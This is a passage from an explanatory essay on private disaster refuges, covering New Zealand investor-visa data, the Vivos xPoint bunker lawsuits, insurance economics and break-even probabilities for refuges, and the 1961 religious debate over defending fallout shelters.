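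| Period | Applications | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to March 2025 | 115 | about 4 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 637 | 53 |
| April to 25 September 2026 | 312 | about 54 |

The fourteenfold jump followed new rules that made the visa easier to get, so it isn't clear evidence of alarm. The minimum investment fell from NZ$15 million to NZ$5 million (about US$3 million) for riskier investments, and to NZ$10 million for safer ones such as bonds. The government also dropped the English-language requirement and cut the time that some applicants must spend in the country to three weeks. Lowering the minimum by two-thirds would attract more applicants even if their fears hadn't changed. The change also came about ten weeks after Trump returned to office, so the totals alone can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of American politics.

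The war with Iran is a cleaner test, because the minimum investment stayed the same when it began. The monthly average of applications hardly changed in the months after the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, though it should have risen if rich people were applying out of fear of a wider war.

American applications seem to have slowed. In February 2026 the Taipei Times reported 573 applications, nearly 40% of them from Americans. By September Americans had filed 305, or 32% of the total, which implies that they made only about a fifth of the applications in between. Some Americans had probably been waiting for the cheaper visa and applied as soon as it opened, so a slowdown was likely. Even so, these numbers show no sign of a wartime rush.

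Applicants from China, Hong Kong and Taiwan together made 350 applications, more than the Americans did. Some may well want a way out in case of a war over Taiwan or a political crackdown. Others may want clean air or a school place for their children. The agency's figures show only applicants' nationality, so we can't tell from them why people applied.

Robbie Paul, who runs a venture-capital firm in Auckland, has worked with more than 30 applicants. He told the Taipei Times that many of the Americans talked about escaping the Trump administration, and that he had never heard an applicant talk that way about Biden or Obama. This is good evidence of a political motive, though it comes from one adviser's clients. Wanting to live under a different government is also different from expecting society to break down, although the two overlap for people who fear a dictatorship.

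Courtney and Jim Andelman, venture capitalists from California whose family was the 100th to get the visa, gave other reasons. Courtney had loved New Zealand since a backpacking trip 30 years earlier, and the couple thought its technology companies were a good investment. They decided not to buy a house there, partly because visa holders may buy only very expensive ones. The agency counts the Andelmans the same way it would count a family with a stocked farmhouse, even though the Andelmans have no house in New Zealand to go to in a crisis.

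### What surveys of the rich ask

The Swiss bank UBS surveys its billionaire clients every year. In *What's the top concern among billionaires?*, Ma (2025) reports that 36% of those surveyed had moved country at least once and another 9% were considering it. Their main reasons were a better quality of life (36%), geopolitical concerns (36%) and more efficient tax arrangements (35%). These percentages add up to more than 100%, so some people must have given more than one reason.

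Of the three, only "geopolitical concerns" could include fear of collapse, and it could equally mean sanctions, a trade dispute or a hostile government. When respondents to the same survey were asked what might harm markets over the next 12 months, the top two answers were tariffs (66%) and major geopolitical conflict (63%), while only 14% chose climate change. Because that question was about investments, the answers don't show whether billionaires fear for their safety. Very few studies reach actual billionaires, as this one did, but its respondents were all clients of one bank and were not asked about refuges.

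In May 2026, Apex Capital Partners, a firm that arranges second citizenships, surveyed 1,733 Americans with household incomes above $200,000. Six in ten said they would consider leaving the United States within five years. Apex's founder, Nuri Katz, called the result "a blessing for my company" in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *No country for rich men*.

Lichtenberg compares the result with a Gallup poll in which about 20% of all Americans wanted to move abroad permanently, and concludes that the desire is three times as common among the affluent. The comparison is shaky because the questions were different, and a person who would consider leaving at some point in five years may not want to go. The survey also mostly covers well-paid professionals, since an income of $200,000 is far less than a person would need to build a private bunker.

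Among those open to leaving, 68% gave cost of living and taxes as a reason and 54% the political climate. Public safety, the reason closest to a fear of disorder, came fourth with 29%. Europe was by far the most popular destination, at 42%. Someone worried about nuclear war is unlikely to choose Europe, but it makes sense for someone who wants cheaper healthcare or a different government. Katz said his clients on the left feared Trump and those on the right feared that a socialist would succeed him. A second passport gives both groups the option to leave, and it costs much less than moving.

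### How big the bunker trade is

Americans spend far more on supplies than on shelters. The Week's *Ready for the apocalypse* cites a survey by the comparison site Finder that put spending on prepping gear at $11 billion in 2023. That figure is rough because respondents had to remember what they spent and decide what counted as prepping. Even so, the $137 million shelter market is only a little over 1% of it. At $20,000 each, the price of Atlas Survival Shelters' cheapest model, $137 million would buy fewer than 7,000 shelters in a country of more than 130 million households.

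Sellers mostly describe growth in multiples. Ron Hubbard of Atlas said that fears of unrest since 2020 had tripled his sales. After the strikes on Iran, he said orders had risen "tenfold" and that two members of Trump's cabinet were among his customers, according to The Washington Times (2026). Neither sales claim comes with a starting number. A small manufacturer could go from three orders a month to thirty and truthfully report a tenfold rise. If the whole American shelter market had grown tenfold and stayed at that level for a year, it would still have been worth about an eighth of Finder's estimate for gear.

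### Vivos and its 575 bunkers

Court cases have made one bunker business, Vivos xPoint, unusually easy to examine. It occupies the former munitions depot in South Dakota that Mark O'Connell visited, and its owner, Robert Vicino, calls it the largest survival community on earth. When the Associated Press (2017) covered its launch, he said it had room for 5,000 people. The Independent's *These doomsday shelters for the 1%* presented it as a place for wealthy families.

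It has filled slowly. In late 2024 Vicino told Pfankuch, a reporter for South Dakota News Watch, that he had leased more than 200 of the bunkers. In May 2026 his son Dante, who runs the site, told the Wall Street Journal for *A Luxury Survivalist Community Is Tearing Itself Apart* (2026) that about a third of the 575 were leased and a few dozen occupied full-time. A third is about 190, so the number of leases does not seem to have grown in those 18 months. A lawyer bringing a class action against the company in September 2025 counted more than 150 tenants. These figures are approximate, but they all indicate that most of the bunkers are empty about a decade after the project began.

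FindLaw's *Vivos xPoint Investment Group, LLC v. Daniel Sindorf*, a South Dakota Supreme Court opinion of April 2026, reports that Sindorf paid $35,000 in 2020 for a 99-year lease on an empty, unfinished concrete shell that he had to make habitable. The lease price had started at $25,000 and later rose to $55,000. By September 2026 the company was also selling bunkers outright for $75,000, according to Pfankuch (2026), in *Igloo bunkers owner sued in federal RICO civil fraud lawsuit*.

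The advertised price leaves out most of the cost. Pfankuch found that Vivos charged $3,000 for a water connection, $111 a month for common areas and $1,124 a year in ground rent in 2024. Fitting out the shell can cost more than the lease. One woman alleges in a lawsuit that she paid about $94,000 for construction that Vivos had not finished four years later. County records show that a Vivos company bought three parcels at the site for $2.5 million in 2020, so about 70 leases at $35,000 would have covered the purchase.

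Tenants complain most about things they expected and did not get. The company's promotional video shows a restaurant, a medical clinic, a pool and a stable, but most of the planned amenities do not exist. Vicino says the contract doesn't guarantee them and blames delays on a shortage of workers. The lease also protects him with a clause, quoted in Vivos xPoint Investment Group's *Appellant's Brief*, in which tenants agree that they have not relied on any advertising or website material outside the contract.

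By late 2024 Pfankuch had counted at least 16 lawsuits or other legal actions involving the site, over evictions, refunds and unfinished work. Vicino blamed "bad apples". Sindorf's case began with a dispute over dogs off their leads. Vivos moved to evict him for allegedly brandishing a gun, which he said he had drawn to protect himself from the dogs. He argued that the lease was worthless because Vivos could change the community rules whenever it liked. The Supreme Court disagreed, but held that any new rules must be reasonable and made in good faith. It sent the case back without deciding what had happened with the gun.

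The newest suit against Vicino, filed in September 2026, is for fraud and racketeering. Xiong Xiong, from New Jersey, says he paid $110,000 for a finished bunker and invested $1 million in the company. He also says Vicino diverted funds and charged personal expenses to the business. No court has ruled on these allegations, and Vicino did not respond to Pfankuch's request for comment.

Xiong's million dollars makes him an exception among the publicly named buyers. Vicino listed police officers, retired sheriffs, military personnel and a lawyer among his leaseholders. He also said about 90% of Vivos clients were middle or upper-middle class, according to Fox Business' *Wealthy, middle-class Americans buy bunkers during coronavirus*. One couple from North Dakota saw their bunker as a cheap place to retire. Philippe Briggs, a retired Los Angeles detective, paid $25,000 for his bunker and keeps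 a year's supply of food there. He lives in Las Vegas and uses the bunker for holidays because the fishing and hunting nearby are good. He told the Journal he could also use it in an emergency, "if I can get there".

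## When a refuge is good insurance

Philippe Briggs's $25,000 bunker in South Dakota is good value only if a catastrophe is likely enough and the bunker would improve his chance of surviving it, which depends partly on whether he could get there from Las Vegas. Economists can work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the bunker to be worth its price, though they can't tell him how likely one is. The same method works for a billionaire's estate.

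### Why people insure

Economists usually start from expected utility. Utility measures how well off a person is, and expected utility is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An extra $1,000 generally matters less to people the more they already have, so losing a large sum hurts more than winning the same sum helps. Economists call this risk aversion.

Suppose a household has $200,000 in total wealth, including a $150,000 house that has a 1% chance of burning down this year. The average loss is $1,500. If the household's utility rises with the logarithm of its wealth, a common assumption, it would pay up to about $2,750 to eliminate the risk. An insurer with thousands of similar customers can predict its yearly claims fairly well, so it can charge $1,800 and both sides gain.

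A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the average loss. The economist David Cleeton points out that even a slightly risk-averse person would insure in full at that price. Real insurers charge more to cover their costs. According to Loubergé and Dionne's (2024) survey of the field, *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*, Jan Mossin showed in 1968 that it is best to leave part of the loss uncovered at these higher prices.

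In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker extended the theory to precautions people take themselves. A household worried about fire can buy a policy, which is market insurance, fit sprinklers as self-insurance, or replace old wiring as self-protection. Where nobody sells insurance, a risk-averse person will spend on both kinds of precaution until more safety is no longer worth the extra cost, which usually leaves some risk. Ehrlich and Becker also found that self-insurance and market insurance are substitutes, so a family with a generous fire policy has less reason to buy sprinklers. Market insurance can encourage self-protection, however, as when an insurer lowers the premium for a house with safe wiring. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) argues that self-insurance and self-protection also help explain why some Americans have no health insurance.

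The premium on a fire policy falls when fires become rarer, but a bunker costs the same to build whether the chance of war is one in ten or one in ten thousand. This is a large disadvantage of self-insurance such as a bunker, and it makes rare events, including the disasters refuges are built for, the hardest to justify self-insuring against.

### Why no company sells the policy

Insurers can promise to pay for a fire because only a few of their customers' houses burn down in any year. Karl Borch, whose 1962 work Loubergé and Dionne treat as the foundation of the subject, distinguished individual risks such as fire from social risks, which affect the whole economy. Pooling can almost eliminate individual risks, but it can only share out a social risk, because there is nobody outside the pool to pay.

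Cutler and Zeckhauser (1999) describe how this limits real insurers in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*. A hurricane can damage every house an insurer covers in Florida, so covering more houses there doesn't spread the risk. Insurers therefore buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, or swap Florida hurricane risk for California earthquake risk. Cutler and Zeckhauser call an event a "cataclysm" if it strains the reserves of the world's insurers, and they arbitrarily set the threshold at $5 billion of insured losses. Hurricane Andrew cost insurers $15.5 billion in 1992. Cutler and Zeckhauser thought a major earthquake in Tokyo might cost nearly $1 trillion.

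For losses of that size they looked to financial markets and governments. Even $10 billion was small beside the $6 trillion of shares then traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and a government can spread a cost over many years. A collapse would remove both. Share prices would fall too, and a government unable to keep order couldn't raise taxes to pay claims. Policyholders would have no court in which to sue their insurer, and even if they were paid, there might be nothing to buy.

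PropertyCasualty360's *The Nuclear Problem and Domestic Terrorism* (2017) says American property policies exclude losses from war, revolution and the discharge of a nuclear weapon, even by accident. In 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the car insurer State Farm told customers it would not pay for damage from nuclear blasts or fallout. "No insurance company could withstand the financial impact of insuring a nuclear accident," its spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Insurer Adds Nuclear Exclusion for Cars*. Jubilee General's *Five Powers War Exclusion* reproduces a standard clause that excludes any loss from a war between Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China.

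Insurers could keep selling such cover at a much higher price. Cutler and Zeckhauser give two reasons why they tend to withdraw instead: regulators may hold prices down, and insurers fear unlimited losses so much that they would want a prohibitive price. After terrorist bombs in London in 1992, insurers and reinsurers stopped covering terrorism. *Insurability of pandemic risks* ties the price of cover partly to whether pandemic losses coincide with losses in the capital markets and in the insurer's other business. An insurer has less money to pay claims if its investments have just fallen too.

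Other precautions are worth more when insurance isn't available. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) repeats Richard Zeckhauser's example of a town that has one $10,000 fire a year and no fire insurance. The town may sensibly pay $12,000 a year for a fire engine, because the engine also spares each family the risk of ruin. If the townspeople could pool the risk, the engine would be worth only $10,000. Likewise, rich people who can't insure against collapse aren't necessarily making a mistake if they spend more on a shelter than its average benefit in dollars.

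### The wealth puzzle

The theory makes it harder to defend billionaires' bunkers as insurance. If the owner of the $150,000 house had $1 billion and the same attitude to risk, they would pay at most $1,500.11 to eliminate the 1% chance of fire, whereas the ordinary household would pay up to $2,750. A premium of $1,800 is therefore worth paying for the household but not for the billionaire, who can easily afford to replace the house.

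Mossin proved more generally that if people become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer, and insurance costs more than the fair price, richer people will buy less cover against a fixed loss. Loubergé and Dionne observe that insurers would then flourish in poor countries and decline in rich ones, which is the opposite of what happens.

Studies of individual customers also contradict the prediction. In *Wealth and Insurance Choices*, Gropper and Kuhnen (2025) examined records for 63,000 Americans and found that wealthier people had better life insurance, even after allowing for how much their dependants would need. An earlier draft found the same pattern for homeowners' insurance. Most people in the sample had middling incomes, however, so the study can't show what billionaires do.

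The simplest solution to the puzzle is that Mossin assumed the possible loss stays the same as wealth rises. Rich people usually have more to lose, and Loubergé and Dionne think this is enough to resolve it. The point applies especially to a refuge, because a refuge is meant to protect its owner's life.

Cook and Graham worked out how people should treat things that money can't replace, such as life, health or a family pet. They define the "ransom" value of such a thing as the most its owner would pay to keep it if they would otherwise certainly lose it. Someone with $200,000 can't pay a ransom of $1 million, but a billionaire can and would. The ransom therefore rises with wealth even if the rich and the poor love life equally.

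Their theory also distinguishes insurance from protection. Parents have no financial reason to insure the life of a young child, who earns nothing, but they will pay a great deal to keep the child safe. Money paid after a death can't make up for the loss, so it makes sense for people to insure a life for less than it is worth to them and to spend more on protecting it. A refuge may be self-insurance against war, but its owner mostly wants protection against dying.

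### Putting a price on survival

People put a price on small risks to their lives whenever they take a dangerous job for higher pay or buy a cheaper car with fewer safety features. The value of a statistical life expresses that price per death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That total isn't what any one of them could pay to save their own life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023.

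In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones explain why the figure rises as people get richer. They were trying to account for the growth in American health spending from 5.2% of national resources in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. A third car or "yet another television" adds little to a person's happiness, but an extra year of life gives them a whole year to enjoy everything else.

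In their model the utility of one year is

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is yearly consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and b sets how good it is to be alive. Dividing by the value of one more dollar of consumption turns this into money, and a year of life is then worth

b × c^γ − c / (γ−1).

If γ is more than 1, which Hall and Jones think likely, the value of a year of life grows faster than consumption. For example, suppose γ is 2 and a year of life is worth four times what a person consumes in a year. If consumption doubles, the value of the year becomes four and a half times as large.

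Other economists find that the value of survival rises more slowly with income. In *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022) studied wages and deaths at work in Taiwan between 1982 and 1997. After allowing for workers choosing jobs partly by how much danger they will accept, the economists found that a 10% rise in income went with a rise of between about 6.5% and 9% in the value of survival. Most earlier estimates they review run from about 5% to 10%. The value of a statistical life in Taiwan rose fivefold while household earnings rose 60%, which seems to support Hall and Jones, but that comparison doesn't allow for how workers choose jobs.

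Either way, the value rises with income, which is enough for the reply to Mossin. How much it rises among the very rich is guesswork, because these studies cover factory workers and survey respondents rather than the very rich.

### The break-even probability

The value of a refuge can now be worked out from four numbers. Let p be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, q the amount by which the refuge raises the owner's chance of surviving it, and V the money value the owner puts on survival. The refuge is then worth p × q × V a year on average. If it costs c a year, it breaks even when p × q × V = c, or

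p = c / (q × V).

A refuge is worth buying if the buyer thinks the yearly chance is higher than this, and otherwise not. Here c now stands for cost, including upkeep and the return the money could have earned elsewhere. The two illustrative cases below use a cost of 7% of the purchase price.

Suppose a billionaire buys a refuge for $10 million, the bottom of Oppidum's price range, so c is $0.7 million. Suppose also that the refuge would save its owner in one catastrophe out of five, so q is 0.2, and that V is $500 million. The break-even probability is then 0.7 / (0.2 × 500), or 0.7% a year, which is about one chance in 143.

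The household buys a $40,000 shelter, the price of Rising S's smallest model, so c is $2,800. A small buried shelter would probably help less than a stocked estate with its own power, so q is 0.05. V is $13 million, close to the official American figure. The break-even probability is about 0.43%, or one chance in 232.

On these numbers, a shelter is a better deal for the household than for the billionaire, because the household's V is 38 times smaller but its costs are 250 times smaller. Sharing the shelter improves the deal for both. If the household has four members and the shelter protects them all equally, V is $52 million and the break-even probability falls to about 0.11%.

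The $500 million is the least certain of these figures. Suppose a billionaire has an income of $50 million a year, 625 times that of a household earning $80,000. If the value of survival rises half as fast as income in percentage terms, V is about $325 million, and if it rises at the same rate, V is about $8 billion. The break-even probability could therefore be anywhere between about 0.04% and 1.1%. Hall and Jones's model would give an even lower probability.

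Interpreting these percentages requires an estimate of the danger. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Tetlock et al. (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Spread evenly over 21 years, these are about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

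Neither purchase in the example would be worth making on the specialists' estimate, or on the superforecasters' lower one. The question they were asked also included wars that would leave most refuge owners unharmed, such as one between India and Pakistan. But a shelter is also meant for pandemics and civil disorder, and someone who adds in those risks could reasonably arrive at a total above 0.43%. A buyer could make that judgement without knowing anything secret or believing that collapse was likely. A yearly chance of 0.5% still leaves about a 90% chance that nothing happens for 20 years.

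Ehrlich and Becker suspected that people who enjoy risk could have as much reason to pay for self-protection as people who avoid it. A founder who has risked everything on a start-up can still want a refuge to help them survive a collapse.

The same reasoning applies to rich and poor, but the rich can more easily afford to act on it. A $10 million refuge costs a billionaire 1% of their fortune, while a $40,000 shelter costs a household earning $80,000 half a year's income. The household needs that $2,800 a year for other things, some of which also save lives. To be worth $2,800 a year, the shelter has to cut one person's yearly chance of death by about one in 4,600, which is nearly twice the average American's yearly chance of dying on the road. A household could probably buy more safety for less with a newer car or better medical care. A billionaire already has both, so an unlikely catastrophe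 may be one of the few remaining dangers they can reduce by spending money.

### If the refuge doesn't work

The estimate of q is the product of three probabilities. Suppose the billionaire has a 70% chance of reaching the refuge in time and, once there, a 70% chance that its machinery works and the guards stay loyal. Suppose also that the refuge would save their life in only 40% of catastrophes, because in the rest they would have survived at home or died anyway. Multiplying the three gives 0.196, close to the 0.2 in the example. Halving any one of them halves q and doubles the break-even probability.

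| Gain in chance of survival (q) | Billionaire's break-even probability | Household's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28% a year | 0.04% a year |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 2.8% | 0.43% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | Impossible (140%) | 22% |

If an expensive refuge adds only one percentage point to its owner's chance of survival, it makes sense only for someone who expects a catastrophe about every seven years. If it adds one-tenth of a point, it isn't worth buying even if catastrophe is certain. A rich buyer who gets no more protection than the household also needs a yearly chance of catastrophe of 2.8%, which is more than ten times the specialists' estimate for nuclear war. Luxury fittings such as a bowling lane add to the price without improving the owner's chance of survival, so they are much harder to justify as insurance than an air filter.

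Nobody knows q precisely for a real refuge. Past disasters give only rough guidance, whereas a fire insurer can look up how often it has paid claims. The owner of a silo flat can test the generator and check the food stores, but can't rehearse a breakdown of public order, which many owners say they fear most. The five men who questioned Douglas Rushkoff were trying to estimate q when they spent most of an hour on their guards. Most sellers' advertising is about the things affecting q that money can improve, such as the thickness of the concrete, and these may not be the things most likely to fail.

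### Holidays and resale

A low q matters less if the refuge costs almost nothing to keep. In Risk & Insurance's *The Ultra-wealthy Prep for Doomsday* (2018), Steve Bitterman of Vault Insurance, which sells to wealthy clients, said that people who buy first-rate property in remote places are "not going to lose money". They get a holiday home and somewhere to disappear to if they have to. Others use their bunkers to store art or cars.

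Suppose the billionaire's $10 million refuge is a farmhouse by a lake. Its value rises 3% a year, and the family would otherwise spend $300,000 a year on holidays. Subtracting both from the $0.7 million leaves a net cost of $100,000, and with q at 0.2 the break-even probability drops from 0.7% to 0.1%. A farmhouse with no blast doors may protect its owner less well, but even if q is only 0.05, the break-even probability is 0.4%, a little below that of the household with its steel box.

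The saving is real only if the family would have paid for those holidays anyway and someone will want to buy the house later. Bitterman's confidence about prices is more plausible for a lakeside estate than for a windowless silo flat that no bank will lend on. Vivos tenants who lease a concrete shell for 99 years can't count on resale value either, because about two-thirds of the bunkers around them are empty.

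In the extreme case c is zero. Richard Branson and his family sheltered from a hurricane in the wine cellar on his Caribbean island in September 2017. He already had the cellar, so any protection it gave was free. Tim Chang's rental houses may be close to this case, and almost any chance of trouble would make it sensible to keep one stocked. That is a good defence of Chang's judgement, but it doesn't apply to a purpose-built bunker.

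### What an owner gets after a collapse

Fire insurance pays out while the rest of the economy still works, so a family whose house burns down can hire a builder, sleep in a hotel and send the children to the same school. A refuge owner who survives a collapse has to live in whatever society is left, and their fortune may no longer exist.

This lowers V, because the official figures come from people who were paying for more years of ordinary life. Hall and Jones's model gives a rough idea of how much. If γ is still 2 and a year of ordinary life is still worth four times yearly consumption, a year in which a survivor's consumption is halved is worth three-quarters as much, measured in the money that person would pay now. If consumption falls to a quarter, the year is worth only a quarter as much, and the household's break-even probability rises from 0.43% to about 1.7%. If consumption falls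 to a fifth, life in the model is no better than death.

Most people who have lived through famines and sieges wanted to go on living, so the last result shows the limits of a model that values only consumption. The model leaves out family and friends, who could raise or lower V. A parent may value survival more if the children are in the shelter too, and much less if they are not. The length of the emergency also matters. A shelter that gets its owner through two weeks of fallout into a damaged but functioning country protects something close to ordinary life, while a bunker for the permanent end of society does not.

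### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Some people defend preparation by arguing that a collapse would do so much harm that its probability hardly matters. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made the most rigorous argument of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

If each step up in severity makes a disaster three times as harmful but only half as likely, each step adds one and a half times as much expected harm as the last, and the total has no limit. The worst disasters dominate the expected harm even though they are the least likely. Economists call a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme events falls off slowly, and Weitzman showed that ignorance can produce such a distribution. People have seen few catastrophes, so they can't rule out that the worst ones are much more common than the record suggests. If utility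 also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should be willing to give up almost anything today to reduce the danger.

Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" but did not recommend unlimited spending. He thought the harm had to be given some ceiling, comparable to the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. But the right amount to spend then depends heavily on that ceiling, and neither theory nor data is much help in setting it.

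William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about utility and the tail, and that taken literally it implies society should spend without limit on the remotest dangers. Robert Pindyck of MIT added that climate change isn't the only possible catastrophe. Nuclear terrorism and pandemics have tails too, and society can't spend almost everything it has on each of them. Critics also worry that this reasoning rewards whoever can describe the worst disaster, which is a particular problem with bunker sellers because they have a financial interest in doing so.

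Weitzman was writing about what a whole society should do, and his result doesn't carry over easily to one buyer. V limits the harm, since a refuge can save at most the lives of the people inside. A refuge is also less likely to help in worse disasters, so q falls towards zero as the catastrophe becomes more extreme. Reducing carbon emissions works at least as well against extreme warming as against mild warming, but a shelter that works in a two-week emergency may be useless in a ten-year one.

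His point about ignorance is more useful to a buyer. Someone who is 90% confident that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.05%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 5%, should use the weighted average, which is about 0.55%. That is enough to justify the household's shelter, even though the buyer thinks the yearly chance is probably only a tenth of the break-even level. Nearly all of the 0.55% comes from the pessimists' estimate, so the purchase makes sense only if it is reasonable to give them a 10% chance of being right.

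### Paying to prevent the disaster

Most households can do nothing about the chance of nuclear war, so self-insurance is the only kind of precaution they can take. A billionaire can also fund pandemic research, talks between governments or a campaign for arms control, or follow Max Levchin's advice and spend money on addressing the causes of unrest.

One way to compare the two kinds of spending is to ask how much the billionaire's $0.7 million a year, if spent on prevention, would have to cut the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. The answer depends on whose losses count. Suppose the billionaire has a 40% chance of dying in the catastrophe without a refuge. Counting only their own life, the expected loss in a catastrophe is then 40% of $500 million, or $200 million. The last column of the table compares the cut needed with the specialists' estimate of nuclear risk, 0.24% a year.

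| What the billionaire counts | Loss if the catastrophe happens | Cut needed in its yearly chance | Share of the nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own life | $200 million | 0.35 percentage points | More than all of it |
| Own life and a $1 billion fortune | $1.2 billion | 0.06 points | About a quarter |
| Own life and a $200 billion fortune | About $200 billion | 0.00035 points | About 1/700 |
| The lives of 10 million strangers, at $13 million each | $130 trillion | 0.0000005 points | About 1/450,000 |

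On the specialists' estimate of the risk, a billionaire who cares only about staying alive should pay for neither a refuge nor prevention. Abolishing nuclear war would be worth about $480,000 a year to them and the refuge about $240,000, both less than the $0.7 million cost. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 0.7%, the refuge would break even, but prevention would have to halve the danger to do as well, which no single donor could expect. Counting the loss of a $1 billion fortune changes little. On the specialists' estimate, prevention would still have to remove a quarter of the world's nuclear risk to break even, and nobody can do that for the price of a few researchers. But someone with $200 billion in shares has a selfish reason to pay for prevention, because a bunker can't protect the shares and breaking even would take a reduction in risk of only one part in 700, which is at least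 imaginable.

Counting other people's lives changes the result far more than being richer does. Someone who valued strangers' lives at only a hundredth of the official figure would still need to cut the risk by only one part in about 4,500. On these figures, the strongest economic case for prevention is its benefit to people who will never pay for it.

That is also why prevention gets too little money. Each rich person gains when another one pays, so all of them have a reason to wait. Insurers solve a small version of this problem by giving discounts for safe wiring, but none of them covers collapse, so nobody offers a discount for making it less likely. The results of prevention are also harder to see than a bunker. A donor who pays for talks between two governments will never know whether they stopped a war. Tetlock and his co-authors asked their forecasters how much particular policies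 would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe, but such forecasts are even harder to check than q.

A very rich person can easily afford both a refuge and prevention, but buying the refuge weakens the incentive to pay for prevention. If a refuge cuts a billionaire's chance of dying in the catastrophe from 40% to 20%, the risk to the billionaire's life is valued at $100 million instead of $200 million, so prevention is worth half as much as a way to protect that life. This is an economic version of the claim that people with somewhere to go care less about what everyone else depends on. The argument applies best to owners who think only about their own survival. For someone with $200 billion in shares, the refuge lowers the expected loss by about one part in 2,000, so the financial reason to prevent a collapse stays almost exactly as strong as before.

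## The disconnect argument and the replies to it

Max Levchin thinks prepping is a moral miscalculation, and he asks preppers what they have given to their local homeless shelter. The Billfold quotes him telling Osnos that this question "connects the most" to the income gap and that every fear except the one of "the pitchforks" is "artificial". He was too dismissive of the other fears, since COVID-19 appeared about three years later and donations to homeless shelters would not have prevented it.

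Critics of private refuges tend to combine four claims. The character claim is that people who build refuges care less about others than similar people who don't. The causation claim is that they made their money from the dangers they are now fleeing. The incentive claim is that anyone with a way out has less reason to maintain what everyone else depends on. The fairness claim is that wealth shouldn't decide who survives. The character and causation claims wouldn't apply to a generous dentist with a shelter in the garden, but the incentive and fairness claims still would.

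Defenders have five common replies, and none of them deals with all four claims.

| Reply | Claim it weakens | Claims it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| An owner can also give money or campaign | Character, and partly incentive | Causation, fairness |
| People with fire insurance still support the fire service | Incentive, in part | Character, causation, fairness |
| A family that prepares needs less from rescuers | Fairness, in a short emergency | Character, causation, incentive |
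| A purchase doesn't reveal its owner's motive | Character | Causation, incentive, fairness |
| Most owners didn't cause most of the dangers | Causation, for most owners | Character, incentive, fairness |

### A gun at the shelter door

Americans had much of this argument in 1961, when the people with shelters were middle-class homeowners. That August, Time's *Gun Thy Neighbor?* quoted a Chicago suburbanite who planned to mount a machine gun at his hatch to keep the neighbours out. Charles Davis, a hardware dealer in Austin, kept four rifles and a pistol in his shelter and had tear gas ready in case the neighbours got in before he did. Keith Dwyer, a civil defence coordinator in California, warned that 150,000 refugees from Los Angeles might reach one small town, and recommended a pistol in every survival kit.

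The magazine asked clergymen for their views, and they disagreed. Hugh Saussy, an Episcopal priest in Atlanta, said that a Christian should give up his place in the shelter to anyone who wanted it, though Saussy didn't expect people to do so. Earl Kalland, the dean of a Baptist seminary in Denver, thought it wrong to give a child's place to a tramp. Francis Filas, a Jesuit theologian, applied the principle of double effect, which permits some good acts that have an unintended bad result. Filas said that an owner with limited air and food could bar the door, but could use violence only if intruders would otherwise ruin the shelter.

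Saussy's answer annoyed another Jesuit, L. C. McHugh, who had taught ethics at Georgetown University. McHugh thought it required people to love their neighbours more than themselves. McHugh (1961) set out his own position in *America*, the Jesuit magazine he helped to edit. He argued that during an attack a shelter is worth as much as life itself, because nothing else will keep the family alive. A shelter also has a fixed capacity, and each person above that number lowers everyone's chance of survival. In his view, the family has the first right to the space because the father built it for them, and that right means nothing if he lets in so many neighbours that everyone dies. McHugh concluded that people who try to break in are "unjust aggressors", and that the owner may repel them as he would any attacker.

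McHugh's rules were less harsh than the headlines suggested. He thought a single person who gave up a place to someone else showed the greatest love, but that parents should think twice, because they would be giving away their children's safety too. Once the family was inside, the owner could admit others if this didn't put the family at undue risk, though McHugh doubted that the owner had any serious duty to do so. If the whole family was willing to sacrifice itself, he advised them to build the shelter in the neighbour's garden, so that the neighbour could reach it faster. He left readers to decide whether to have a revolver.

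Reinhold Niebuhr, the country's best-known Protestant theologian, accused McHugh of "justifying murder", and Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called his position "utterly immoral". Methodist bishops, Jewish leaders and the evangelist Billy Graham also opposed home shelters, according to American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom'd*. The critics mostly passed judgment without giving arguments, and they didn't say what a father should do when letting in one more person would endanger everyone inside.

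Some critics asked what kind of society the survivors would make. Dun thought the people most needed after an attack were the least likely to dig "a private mole-hole that has no room for his neighbor". An editorial in the *Christian Century*, a Protestant magazine, asked who would want to live in a social order created by people who had shot their neighbours (quoted in Futility Closet's *Shelter Morality*, 2019). Former President Eisenhower said he would walk out of a very fine shelter if his wife and children weren't in it. Critics welcomed this as support, but McHugh was defending shelters for families, so he could have agreed with Eisenhower.

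George Forell, a Lutheran theologian, had made a better objection in Time before McHugh wrote. Shooting a neighbour is a certain evil done for an uncertain end, because the owner can't know that the shelter will save his family. The uncertainty is very large for most shelters. If a shelter raises a family's chance of survival by only five percentage points, the owner would be killing someone to protect that small improvement.

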